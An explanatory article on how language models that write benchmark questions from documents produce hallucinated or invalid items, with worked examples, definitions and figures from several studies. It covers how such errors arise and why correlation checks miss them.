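# Hallucination in benchmark questions written by language models, and the effect of context size

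## How a language model writes a benchmark from documents

A benchmark is a set of test questions with official answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure and compare the abilities of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People used to write nearly all of the questions. Now a language model often reads part of a document and writes both a question about it and the official answer.

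Language models also hallucinate, stating as fact things that their source does not support. A hallucination in a chat gives one user a bad answer, but one in a benchmark's answer key takes a point from every model that answers the question correctly. How often this happens is hard to know, because people use machine-written questions largely to avoid having to read them all. A common argument is that the problem should be small as long as the model works from one short piece of text, since that leaves it little room to invent things.

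The *generator* is the model that writes the questions and answers, as distinct from the models that researchers later test with them. An *item* is one question with its official answer, the *gold answer*; a multiple-choice item also has wrong options, or *distractors*. The generator works from a *passage*, a short stretch of source text such as a paragraph or a section. Models process text in *tokens*, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. *Context size* is the amount of source text the generator is given at once, measured in tokens or in separate passages and documents. A *judge model* is a language model that checks or grades items or answers. A *synthetic QA pipeline* is the whole sequence of steps from documents to question-answer pairs, usually with some automatic filtering.

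### Why builders turned to generators

The obvious reason to have a language model write a benchmark is cost. Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026) write in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* that test sets domain experts help design can be very good but are slow and expensive to make, while generated ones scale easily but often contain unrealistic, repetitive or off-topic examples. The expense also recurs. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchBench* that developers quickly optimise their models against any fixed test, until little headroom is left and someone has to write a new one.

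Public test questions leak into the training data of newer models, which, according to *LiveBench*, "can quickly render benchmarks obsolete". Rossiello and Subramaniam (2026) point out, as a symptom of this leakage, that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, drop sharply when someone reorders the answers, rephrases the question or adds a distractor without changing the meaning. They propose generating a fresh benchmark for each evaluation and call the remaining weaknesses of that approach tractable. Those weaknesses presumably include wrong gold answers. Even when the questions are new, a model may have read the source document during training.

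The last reason is that many documents have no existing test. *chATLAS* is an assistant for physicists who work on ATLAS, one of the large particle detectors at CERN, and a general science exam would do little to test whether it can find information in the experiment's own documentation. Its builders therefore generate the test from that documentation (*chATLAS*, 2026). They give a language model each document, or a chunk of it, along with a persona (such as an early-career student or an experienced analyst) and instructions to ask a realistic question that the text answers. The questions then go through automatic checks, and people inspect representative samples. The FLAME pipeline in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same idea to reference works in general and automates the process so that anyone can regenerate the benchmark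 as needed.

### One pipeline, step by step

These pipelines differ in detail but follow the same basic steps. *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026) describes one such pipeline and includes its prompts. A person chooses the documents, and software does everything after that.

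First, the pipeline converts each document to plain structured text and splits it at the section headings, making each section one passage. It discards tables, charts and images. Current models could take in a whole document at once, but Majurski and Matuszek say they split it to spread the questions through the document. They do not present splitting as a protection against invented answers.

Next, the generator reads one passage and lists the topics in it that an exam for experts should cover. Without this step, a model tends to ask about the most obvious thing in the passage. The generator then receives the passage again with one topic from the list and writes a question, the gold answer and a short justification of that answer. For multiple-choice questions, it also writes three distractors. The finished benchmark does not include the justification. The generator writes it only on the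 theory that a model makes fewer mistakes when it has to justify its answer.

The prompt for open-ended questions instructs the model to write a question that is very difficult even for the smartest domain experts and has an answer of a phrase or a sentence. The question must be *self-contained*, meaning that a reader can understand and answer it without the passage, so it can't use phrases like "according to the document". The prompt also describes the best questions as ones that need general understanding beyond the specific passage, which seems slightly at odds with the aim of taking every answer from that passage.

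Finally, the models under test answer each question without access to the passage. For multiple-choice questions, a program compares the chosen letter with the gold answer. For open-ended questions, a judge model decides whether the response contains the content of the gold answer. The score is the share of answers marked correct. In ordinary use, no separate step checks whether the gold answers are right. Majurski and Matuszek ran such checks to study their method, but they leave adding an automatic verifier to the process for future work.

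One of their examples uses a passage of about 80 words from SQuAD 2.0, a collection of short texts with human-written questions. It describes how the French took two forts, Oswego and William Henry, from the British in 1756 and 1757. After the second victory, France's native allies broke the terms of surrender and attacked the retreating British column, killing soldiers and capturing men, women and children. The French, who were guarding the column, refused to protect the captives. The last sentence is about French naval deployments in 1757, which also held the fortress of Louisbourg on Cape Breton Island, securing the approach to Quebec from the sea.

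Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, wrote a multiple-choice question from this text about the year in which French naval deployments successfully defended Louisbourg. The options are 1755, 1756, 1757 and 1758, and the gold answer is 1757.

The question is nearly a copy of the passage's last sentence with the year removed. One of the distractors, 1756, also appears in the passage, attached to a different event. Anyone with the passage can confirm the gold answer in seconds, while someone without it has to know a fairly obscure fact about the war. Majurski and Matuszek's whole method relies on this difference. Only the generator is given the passage, so even a middling generator should be able to write questions that it could not answer without it. This seems to be a sound argument that the task is easier for the generator, but it does not give an error rate.

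### How well the generated tests matched human ones

Majurski and Matuszek tested whether such benchmarks measure what human-written ones do. They used 12 existing datasets in which each entry had a text, a human-written question and an answer, and drew 100 entries at random from each dataset. Thirteen generators, from small open models to OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and o4-mini, wrote new questions from the same texts. The researchers then ran models on both sets of questions and compared the scores, but did not compare the questions themselves.

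The human-written questions had to be adapted before the comparison. "What day was the game played on?" makes sense only beside a paragraph about Super Bowl 50, so a language model rewrote it to name the game, the stadium and the city. The model also added wrong answer options, since most of the datasets had none. Eleven of the 12 datasets went through some conversion of this kind, and the twelfth, a computer-security quiz, was already partly machine-made. The human benchmarks therefore reflect people's choice of questions and answers more than their wording.

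The two main results are correlations, both for multiple-choice questions written by a group of five generators. The rank correlation, Spearman's ρ, was 0.91. For *n* models, ρ is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. It equals 1 when the two rankings are identical. The accuracy correlation, Pearson's *r*, was 0.74. It measures how close the pairs of scores come to lying on a straight line.

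With open-ended questions, the same group of generators did worse on ranking, reaching only 0.61. This is hard to reconcile with Majurski and Matuszek's remark that none of their findings depend on the format. The corresponding figure in an appendix, which uses fewer datasets, is 0.92, so the result is not stable. The choice of generator also mattered a great deal. Llama-4-Maverick on its own beat the group, with correlations of 0.92 for rank and 0.82 for accuracy. With gpt-4.1-mini, the accuracy correlation fell to 0.28 because that model wrote long questions with so much detail that nearly every tested model scored close to 100%.

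Majurski and Matuszek call YourBench the closest design to their own. It also cuts the user's documents into rough paragraphs and has language models write the questions, with no human annotation. An earlier version replicated MMLU from documents. The later version, described in *Yourbench* (Shashidhar, Fourrier and colleagues, 2025), reproduced MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, with entirely new questions. Across 86 models, the correlations between accuracy on the new questions and accuracy on the original ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, at a cost of under $15 per model. Majurski and Matuszek spent a similar amount, about $16 for an average run with their most expensive model, split evenly between writing the questions and running the test.

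### Why matching rankings do not show that the items are correct

These correlations do not establish that most of the generated answers are right. Simple arithmetic shows why a generated test can rank models in the same order as a human-written one even if many of its answers are wrong.

Suppose a share *e* of the gold answers is wrong, and no tested model ever gives the same wrong answer as the key. A model that would score *a* on a clean test then scores (1 − *e*) × *a*. If one gold answer in five is wrong, three models that would score 90%, 80% and 70% on the clean test get 72%, 64% and 56%. The rank correlation with the clean test is still exactly 1, because the models stay in the same order. The accuracy correlation is also still exactly 1, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves the points on a straight line.

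Some real faults in the questions will favour one model over another. That would lower the correlations a little, but so would chance, question length and a different mix of topics, so nobody could infer the share of bad items from the correlations.

There is also evidence that rankings agree for reasons unrelated to the particular questions. Majurski and Matuszek generated one test from a review of robotic prosthetic hands and another from a survey of leaked benchmark data. The two tests' rankings of the models correlated at 0.91 for multiple choice and 0.97 for open-ended questions, as high as any correlation in the comparison with human questions. The likely explanation, which they also give, is that both tests measure general capability. Strong models beat weak ones at almost anything, and the 86 models in the YourBench replication ranged from 400 million to 405 billion parameters, so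 a fairly sloppy test could put most of them in order.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists errors in MMLU-Pro's answer key among those that later benchmarks have inherited unchanged, so close agreement with MMLU-Pro is agreement with a partly wrong key. Rank agreement is also unreliable. When Zheng and colleagues had several models write benchmarks in computer science, mathematics, medicine and social reasoning, the match with reference rankings varied sharply from one setting to the next. They treat rank agreement as a sanity check, which seems right, because a scrambled ranking is a warning that something is wrong with the test, but a good ranking rules out few problems.

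Nearly every model agreed with the answer key nearly every time on the gpt-4.1-mini questions, so the key is probably right, but the questions were still a poor test.

The evidence on hallucination comes from Majurski and Matuszek, who had each question, answer and justification rated for correctness from 1 to 10 against the passage. The larger generators averaged above 9.5, and the small ones scored noticeably lower. But the rater was a model, Llama-4-Maverick, and no expert took part in the scoring. Maverick was also one of the 13 generators, so it rated its own output along with the rest, and it had rewritten the human questions in the main comparison. Its instructions were to take the passage and the question as true and assess only the answer, so a question built on a false premise could still score 10.

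An average score of 9.5 out of 10 is consistent with different error rates, so it does not mean that 95% of the answers were right. If the judge gave 10 to every good answer and 1 to every bad one, one answer in 18 would be wrong. If it gave 9 to answers with small blemishes, there might be no wrong answers at all. People would have to read the items to find out which was the case. Majurski and Matuszek read 120 items from a separate run themselves and judged 9 of them incorrect.

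## What counts as a hallucinated benchmark item

Majurski and Matuszek judged 9 of their 120 items incorrect, which is a count of faulty items, not of hallucinations. A generator can invent an answer that happens to be true, or copy its source perfectly and still produce a question that nobody can answer. Researchers also use "hallucination" in more than one sense, so two published rates can differ a lot even if the items are equally good.

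### Faithful and factual

An answer is *faithful* if the text given to the generator supports it. It is *factual* if it is true in the world, whatever that text contains. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) drew this distinction in a study of models that summarise news articles, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) adopted it. A hallucination is an unfaithful answer, so it may still be true.

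The passage about the French campaigns of 1756 and 1757 can illustrate all four combinations. It mentions two captured forts, Oswego and William Henry, and two years, but not which fort fell in which year.

| Gold answer | Faithful | Factual |
|---|---|---|
| French naval deployments defended Louisbourg in 1757 | yes | yes |
| Fort Oswego fell in 1756 | no | yes |
| Fort Oswego fell in 1757 | no | no |
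| French naval deployments defended Louisbourg in 1755, copied from a misprinted version of the passage | yes | no |

The last row uses an imaginary misprint because the real passage gives the correct date. Sources are probably more often out of date than misprinted. In *Healthy LLMs?*, Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) generated a benchmark from British public health guidance and had to remove questions whose source documents contained withdrawn guidance, even though a generator could have copied those answers correctly.

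Accurate scoring depends on whether the gold answer is true. A well-informed model loses a point if the gold answer is the copied misprint, but not if it is "Oswego fell in 1756". Builders should therefore ultimately care about factuality, with faithfulness as a proxy for it.

Support from the passage is a useful stand-in for factuality because anyone with the passage can check it. Checking factuality itself takes an outside authority, which can be hard to define and sometimes controversial (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025, *HalluLens*). Unsupported additions have also tended to be wrong. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of what their summarisers added from outside the article was erroneous. Those were small models from 2020, and current models know far more, so the share of true additions is probably much higher now.

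### Other uses of the word

Some researchers instead use "hallucination" to mean false content. In *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, annotators label an answer a factual hallucination if it contradicts verified sources. By that rule, the copied misprint is a hallucination and "Oswego fell in 1756" is not, which reverses the verdicts above.

Bang and colleagues add the model's training data as a second source that its answers should match. In their example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and answers "Tokyo". They do not call this outdated answer a hallucination, because it matches the training data. If the model is instead given a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and answers "Paris" when asked for the location given in the document, they do call that a hallucination, even though the games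 were in Paris. Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues build questions from Wikipedia and assume that most advanced models were trained on it.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Ji and colleagues classify hallucinations by their relation to the source. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source. An example is a gold answer stating that the French protected the captives taken at Fort William Henry. An *extrinsic* hallucination is a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. A gold answer naming the French commander would be extrinsic because the passage does not mention one, though the answer could still be correct.

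Researchers define intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination differently. Ji and colleagues would call "Oswego fell in 1757" extrinsic, because the passage doesn't settle which fort fell in which year. Maynez and colleagues, who used the terms earlier, call a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents material from the document. Under their definition the same answer is intrinsic, because both the fort and the year are in the passage. Intrinsic and extrinsic rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, since a wrong answer's category can depend on which definition the reviewer follows.

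### Benign and questionable cases

For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) collected ten models' summaries of 75 passages, choosing mostly cases on which automatic detectors disagreed. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked every stretch of text that the passage did not seem to support. Bao and colleagues needed finer labels because they thought readers often welcome true information that the passage doesn't contain, and because the annotators disagreed about some cases.

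They call a clear hallucination *benign* if world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so that a reader would accept it. For example, a summary might refer to "Joe Biden" when the passage has only "President Biden". A case is *questionable* if people disagree about whether it is a hallucination, such as changing "last August" to "the August of last year". They call all other clear hallucinations *unwanted* and divide them into intrinsic and extrinsic.

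Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.749 when the annotators only had to separate consistent summaries from unwanted hallucinations. It fell to 0.679 with "benign" as a third class, and to 0.582 with "questionable" as the third class and benign cases counted as consistent. These figures come from after a round of discussion, before which alpha could be as low as 0. Bao and colleagues take the drop as a reason to have the extra labels, and they accept that the scheme needs more work. The drop is also a sign that people cannot yet apply the labels very consistently.

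The hallucination rate depends heavily on which labels are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B both had unwanted hallucinations in 48% of their summaries. Including questionable and benign cases raises Claude's rate to 83% and Llama's to 68%. All of these rates are high because Bao and colleagues picked difficult cases. A benign hallucination in a gold answer usually doesn't harm a benchmark, so a rate that includes such answers will overstate the damage.

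### Faults that need no invention

Many bad items contain nothing invented. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 5,700 questions from MMLU, which students had compiled from online sources without using a language model. They estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions contained errors, and about a third of the sample had a wrong gold answer. Many of the questions with wrong gold answers were easy, so Gema and colleagues suspect that software garbled the original textbook material.

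They sort the faults into unclear questions, unclear options, no correct option, several correct options and a wrong gold answer. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, use a longer list of 19 categories for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, and it includes false premises and missing information. Items written from the French campaign passage could have any of the main faults:

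| Fault | Example | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | "Which fortress did the naval deployments defend that year?" | no |
| Unclear options | "1757", "the late 1750s" and "during the war" as options for one question | no |
| No correct option | The Louisbourg question with 1757 left out | not necessarily |
| Several equally good answers | "Which fort did the French capture?", with both Oswego and William Henry as options | no |
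| Wrong gold answer | The Louisbourg question with 1756 marked correct | yes, if the generator chose 1756; no, if software mixed up the letters |
| False premise | "In what year did the British capture Fort Oswego from the French?" | yes |

A false premise in a question is easy to overlook because people tend to look for hallucinations in the answer, as Majurski and Matuszek's judge model did. Review forms can also hide such cases. Harris and colleagues classified a question about a made-up country under "ambiguous question", although inventing a country is a clear hallucination.

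Missing context is also hard to catch, because a reviewer may supply it without noticing. Gema and colleagues found that MMLU's law questions assume American law without stating it, so an American lawyer could read dozens of them and see nothing wrong.

*Jais 3* (2026), which presents an Arabic-centred model, also audits existing benchmarks and gives some idea of the mix of faults. Having more than one correct option accounted for 12% of the problems that led to an item's removal, having no correct option for 9%, and missing context for 7%.

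The errors reviewers find also depend on what their checklist asks about. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists to assess a model's answers about papers the scientists had written. Only one noticed fabricated citation details unprompted, and several more did once they had a checklist that asked about them. The study examined answers rather than benchmark questions, but reviewers of benchmark items could easily miss false premises in the same way if their form doesn't ask about them.

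### Hard cases

**A correct inference that the passage never states.** Maynez and colleagues do not count a statement as a hallucination if it can be inferred from the document. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) gives a simple example, in which a model correctly wrote that there were three fugitives. The article did not state the number, but it could safely be inferred by counting the people mentioned. Bao and colleagues are stricter about a summary that described the University of Mississippi as having a diverse student body. They called the statement a benign hallucination because the passage gave the share of minority students and the number of countries represented but did not assess diversity.

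"Oswego fell in 1756" is less clear-cut than it appears in the first table. The passage lists the years and the forts in matching order, and many readers would pair them up. A strict reviewer would object that the sentence lacks the word "respectively" and would be just as grammatical if the forts had fallen in the other order. The strict reading seems better for an answer key, because pairing up lists will eventually produce a false answer.

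Bao and colleagues label the change from "2 hours 45 minutes" to "almost 3 hours" questionable. In a multiple-choice item, whether the rounding matters depends on the other options. "Almost 3 hours" is a good gold answer if the others are 5, 8 and 12 hours, but a bad one if they include "2 hours 45 minutes", which is more accurate. In an open-ended question, it depends on how strictly the judge model grades.

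A generator can also exaggerate a true claim. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) uses the term overgeneralisation for text that stays loosely tied to the source but changes the strength, scope or certainty of a claim. The passage supports the claim that Louisbourg was successfully defended in 1757. A question that assumed the fortress held out for the whole war would rest on a false premise, because the British took it in 1758. Most of the question's wording could still come straight from the passage, so this kind of error is easy to miss.

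Distractors are supposed to be wrong, so an invented one is not a hallucination in any useful sense, but it breaks the item if it happens to be true. Suppose the question is "Which of these forts did the French take from the British?", the gold answer is Fort William Henry, and one distractor is Fort Necessity. A generator relying on the passage may treat Fort Necessity as a safe wrong answer because the passage does not mention it. But George Washington surrendered it to the French in 1754, so the item has two correct answers, even though the gold answer is faithful and factual and nothing in the item contradicts the passage.

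### One set of items, two very different rates

A benchmark item counts as hallucinated if its question or gold answer contains something the source does not support, and as invalid if it cannot be marked fairly.

| Kind of item | Number | Hallucinated | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 83 | no | no |
| Gold answer unsupported but true | 1 | yes | no |
| Gold answer unsupported and false | 2 | yes | yes |
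| Invented premise in the question | 1 | yes | yes |
| Gold answer copied from an outdated source | 1 | no | yes |
| Distractor as good as the gold answer | 6 | no | yes |
| Missing context | 4 | no | yes |
| Unclear options | 2 | no | yes |

The hallucination rate is 4% and the invalid-item rate is 16%. Someone who used "hallucination" to mean a false gold answer would report 3%, counting the two false inventions and the outdated answer. All three figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the 3% would think the benchmark was much better than it is.

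The hallucination rate can also be higher than the error rate. Maynez and colleagues had annotators check the summaries that BBC journalists had written for their own articles, and 77% contained something the article did not support. The researchers presumed that these summaries were factual, since the journalists knew more about the story than they had put in the article. Likewise, if a well-informed model added facts that were not in its source passage, most of its items could be hallucinated even though most were correct.

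In real audits, the number of hallucinations also depends on the definition. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had one model answer questions about heart disease from memory and a second model check each claim against European guidelines. The checker flagged 606 claims as contradicting the guidelines, and the researchers reviewed them all by hand. They classed 284 as true hallucinations, 235 as the checker's mistakes, 50 as differences between sources, and 37 as mismatches between versions of a guideline. True hallucinations were 47% of the flagged claims, or 61% if the differences between sources and versions count as well.

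Harris and colleagues estimate that 5.5% of their generated public health benchmark questions are ambiguous or invalid. In most of those, a distractor was as good as the official answer, so quoting the 5.5% as a hallucination rate would be a mistake.

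## How factual errors enter a generated question and answer

Most of the faulty public health questions that Harris and colleagues found had a second correct option. Errors can also come from the generator's memory or reasoning, an overly demanding prompt, or source text that was damaged before the generator received it. Giving the generator a shorter passage might prevent some of these errors, but it can't repair damaged text.

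### Filling a gap from memory

Suppose a company manual contains the sentence "The system keeps access logs for the standard retention period." The generator produces the question "How long does the system keep access logs?" with "90 days" as the gold answer. The passage contains no number. Ninety days is a common setting, so the answer looks reasonable, but it may be wrong for this company.

A language model writes questions and answers using both the text in its prompt and what it learned in training, and the finished item doesn't show which of the two an answer came from. What the model learned in training is usually accurate for well-known subjects, but for an internal manual it mostly reflects what is usual at other organizations.

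A short passage can make this worse, because the manual may define the standard retention period two pages later, in a section that the pipeline processed separately.

### Memory overriding the passage

Sometimes the generator writes an answer that contradicts the passage, even though the passage contains the correct fact. For example, PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, uses network port 5432 by default. If a company's manual lists port 5433 for its PostgreSQL server, a generator might ask which port the server uses and give 5432 as the gold answer, because that number appeared far more often in its training data.

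Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, tested how well models stick to a text they have been given. Their 4,900 problems are of three kinds:

- **Counterfactual.** The passage supports a false answer. One passage claims that wood is magnetic, and the question asks why a tree branch floats on water. A model that uses only the passage should choose "Wood is magnetic", while one that relies on memory will choose "Wood is buoyant".
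- **Inconsistent.** Two documents disagree. The tiger in the novel *Life of Pi* is called Richard Parker in one and William Shakespeare in the other, and the model should answer "conflict".
- **Unanswerable.** The passage lacks the fact that the question asks for, and the model should answer "unknown".

The researchers tested 18 chat models released up to September 2024. The best model from each of seven developers scored between 30.3% and 76.8% on the three tasks combined, and larger models were not reliably more faithful than smaller ones. Those models are now two years old, so the scores are a poor guide to current generators. The finding about size may apply better to current generators, because larger models contain more information that could contradict the passage.

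A generator has an easier job than the models in this test because it chooses its own question and can avoid asking about the magnetic wood. Even if it asked about the wood and answered "Wood is buoyant", the key would be correct. Overriding the passage with memory causes errors when the passage is right and the memory is outdated or too general, as with the port number. That case is probably more common, since benchmark builders tend to pick documents they trust.

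### What errors from memory look like

In their cardiology study, Masimov and colleagues counted 284 true hallucinations in answers that GPT-5.4 had written from memory. After grouping repeats of the same mistake, they had 59 distinct errors, each confirmed by a practising internist.

| Type of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong number, such as a shifted threshold or dose | 25 |
| Recommendation with the wrong strength or direction | 14 |
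| Wrong class of recommendation or level of evidence | 8 |
| Correct statement applied to the wrong group of patients | 6 |
| Guideline cited for something it does not contain | 6 |

Most of these errors distort real guideline content. The internist also reviewed 100 claims that the automatic checker had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found five wrong. All five were nearly correct. Two gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170, and another upgraded a Class IIa recommendation to Class I, the strongest class.

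Slightly wrong gold answers are especially problematic in multiple-choice items, because good distractors are also close to the gold answer and one of them may be correct. If a guideline says 170 but the generator gives 175 as the gold answer, it could easily include 170 as a plausible wrong option. Scoring then penalizes models that choose the guideline's figure and rewards those that make the generator's mistake.

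The study's design may make invention look rarer than it is. The checker sorted claims by whether the retrieved guideline text supported them, contradicted them or didn't settle them. The 59 errors came from the contradicted claims, and the internist's sample of 100 came from the supported ones. An outright invention, such as a clinical trial that never took place, would tend to fall in the unsettled group, which neither review covered.

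### Hard questions from thin text

Easy questions do little to distinguish strong models, so benchmark builders ask for difficult ones. Majurski and Matuszek prompt the model to write a question that would challenge the smartest experts, whether or not the passage contains anything difficult.

One FaithEval passage shows how a generator could write a question that its source can't answer. The passage gives the share of Dallas commuters who drove to work alone in 2009, and the shares who carpooled and took public transit in 2015. A generator told to write something harder than a question about a single figure might combine the two years and ask whether carpoolers or transit riders were the larger group in 2009. The passage doesn't support an answer, though "carpoolers" is a sensible guess from the 2015 figures. Ming and colleagues use this question as an example of one that a model should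 answer with "unknown", and they explicitly allowed their models to do so. A generator that has to produce five hard questions per passage doesn't have that option unless the builder adds it.

A generator can also make a question hard by making it vague or trivial. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark whose questions come from an automated agent that works from authoritative sources and revises or discards its own drafts. Hardly anyone could answer two of the discarded drafts. One asked for the exact date on which the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, which is more about a web page than about Python. The other asked how much the Bingham Canyon mine would produce at full capacity with copper at 70 cents a pound, and the agent discarded it as ambiguous.

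Selecting the hardest items after generation can concentrate errors, because an item with a wrong gold answer looks very hard. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have wrong gold answers, and the builder keeps only the items that a strong model fails. If the model gets 80% of the 950 correct items right, it fails the other 190. It also fails all 50 incorrect items, unless it gives the same wrong answer as the generator. Incorrect items then make up 21% of the benchmark, up from 5%.

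There is one hand count of unsupported statements from a generator that was given its source text. EntiGraph, introduced in *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), turns a small collection of documents into a large body of training text by having a model list the people, places and ideas in a document and then write about how they relate. GPT-4 Turbo produced 455 million tokens this way from 1.3 million tokens of source text. Yang (2026) reports in *Continually Self-Improving AI* that the researchers read 150 randomly chosen sentences, classed 53% as subjective, and found that the source supported 94.4% of the rest.

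About four of the 70 sentences were unsupported, too few for a precise rate. The 95% confidence interval for the supported share runs from 88.9% to 98.6%. The people judging the sentences had also developed the method. Yang attributes the good result partly to simple source texts and suspects that a complex research paper would lead to more hallucination. That seems likely, though the check did not test it, and it would be a problem for benchmark builders, who often want questions about such papers.

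The prompt required the model to relate things, many of them abstract, that the source might barely connect, and the model often responded with subjective interpretation. Such interpretation is mostly harmless in training text, and Yang sees some value in it, but it is a fault in a gold answer because a well-informed model can reasonably give a different one.

### Wrong inferences and calculations

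A generator can take every fact from the passage and still combine them wrongly. In the Dallas passage, 12.8% of commuters carpooled and 3.5% took transit. If the question is "By what percentage did carpoolers outnumber transit riders?" and the gold answer is 9.3%, that answer is wrong because it gives the difference in percentage points. The correct answer is about 266%, since there were nearly 3.7 times as many carpoolers as transit riders. A reviewer who looks for the two figures will find both in the passage and may not redo the calculation.

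Rewording can also change an answer. Replacing "no higher than 130" with "below 130", for example, excludes 130 itself. One of the five errors the internist found among the accepted cardiology claims was a blood pressure target that wrongly left out 130.

Current leading models rarely fail at arithmetic this simple, but such errors are a bigger concern for a builder who uses a small, cheap model to write thousands of items.

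### False premises

Suppose a passage reads "The committee considered lowering the minimum age from 18 to 16," and the generator produces the question "In what year did the committee lower the minimum age to 16?" The question presents a proposal as something that happened, so no year can be a correct answer.

Requiring questions to be self-contained can also introduce false premises. Documents often use phrases like "this law" and "the second trial", which the generator has to replace with names. If a name appears only in an earlier section that the generator can't see, the generator has to supply one from memory.

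The AA-Omniscience agent's revisions show that adding context can improve a question but can also introduce errors. One draft question was "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" Many cases have done so, so the agent revised the question to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The revised question is much better, but it adds two claims, the court and the year, and a mistake in either could leave it with no correct answer.

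### Distractors that are also correct

A generator that relies on the passage can produce a distractor that is also a correct answer, as with Fort Necessity in the question about forts that the French took. Asking for more plausible distractors can make this error more likely, since the most plausible wrong answers are often close to being right.

A distractor can also be correct because it follows logically from the facts. If a lake is 120 metres deep, "more than 100 metres" and "more than 50 metres" are both true, even if only one matches the wording of the passage.

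Ming and colleagues used a separate judge model to check that each passage supported the intended answer and no other. The Fort Necessity item would pass, because its passage does not mention that fort. The check suits FaithEval, where an answer is correct if the passage supports it. It is weaker protection for a benchmark that tests world knowledge without the passage.

### Garbled source text

A PDF file mainly records where characters sit on a page, so software has to work out the reading order. It may read straight across two columns and join halves of unrelated sentences. It may also flatten exponents, so that "10⁶ cells" becomes "106 cells". If a generator then asks for the number of cells and gives "106" as the answer, the answer matches the extracted text but is far too low. A judge model that compares the answer with the extracted text will approve it, and only someone who opens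 the original document or knows the subject will notice the error.

Masimov and colleagues extracted text from the guidelines with unusual care. They used software designed for two-column pages, entered the tables, figures and boxes by hand, and compared those entries with the PDF side by side. This gave them 627 records that they could treat as equivalent to the guidelines. Few benchmark builders with thousands of documents could do this much manual work. Majurski and Matuszek discard tables and charts, which takes much less work, but the remaining text may still discuss numbers that were only in a table, and the generator is then more likely to make them up.

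### Why the answer gets no independent check

When a model writes a test question, its own answer becomes the key, so there is no independent key to expose a wrong answer, as there is when a model takes an existing test.

An error in the question can also carry into the answer, because a model generates each token based on the ones before it. If the model misreads "considered lowering" as "lowered", it puts the misreading into the question, then writes an answer to fit the question and any justification to fit both. The parts will agree with each other whether or not they are right. Asking the same model to check its work may catch an arithmetic error, but it may miss a factual one because the model relies on the same memory when it rereads.

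For *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues had language models write 154 datasets without source documents. Many of these early and influential tests covered the opinions and personality traits that other models express. A typical prompt asked for a statement that someone with a given view would agree with, and the prompt determined the label. Crowdworkers agreed with 90–100% of the labels. That is reassuring for statements of opinion, because a reader can tell from the statement alone whether it fits the view. The method would work much less well for a heart-rate threshold, which a crowdworker would have to look up.

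Masimov and colleagues drafted their 160 questions with Qwen3-Max and used GPT models, which are from a different family, to answer and check them, so that the two stages would be less likely to share biases. Software then tested whether each question was answerable and whether its numbers matched the guideline records. The internist still corrected 40 of the 160 questions, and had approved only 20 of the first 32. The study does not say what kinds of errors were corrected, so some corrections may only concern wording, but one in four is a high rate for questions that had already been through automatic checks.

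### What a stronger generator changes

A stronger generator should make fewer reading and calculation errors. It should also recall more facts, so the answers it fills in from memory will more often be true, and it is more likely to detect a distractor that is true. In Majurski and Matuszek's study, the larger generators got higher correctness ratings than the small ones. Harris and colleagues had fewer flagged items after they switched generators, but they also changed the prompt.

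But a model that knows more does not necessarily hold back when it doesn't know something. AA-Omniscience measures the two separately. It asks for short factual answers and gives the model no source text and no search tools. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. Jackson and colleagues define the "hallucination rate" as

*i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*),

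where *i* is the number of incorrect answers, *p* the number of partly correct ones and *a* the number of questions that the model declined to answer. Questions answered correctly are left out. The rate is best understood as a guess rate, meaning how often a model that doesn't produce the right answer gives a wrong one anyway. It uses "hallucination" in the sense of false content, since there is no source to be faithful to.

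The current version of the test, described on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, keeps this definition but drops questions that had become too easy. Guess rates vary widely among the leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

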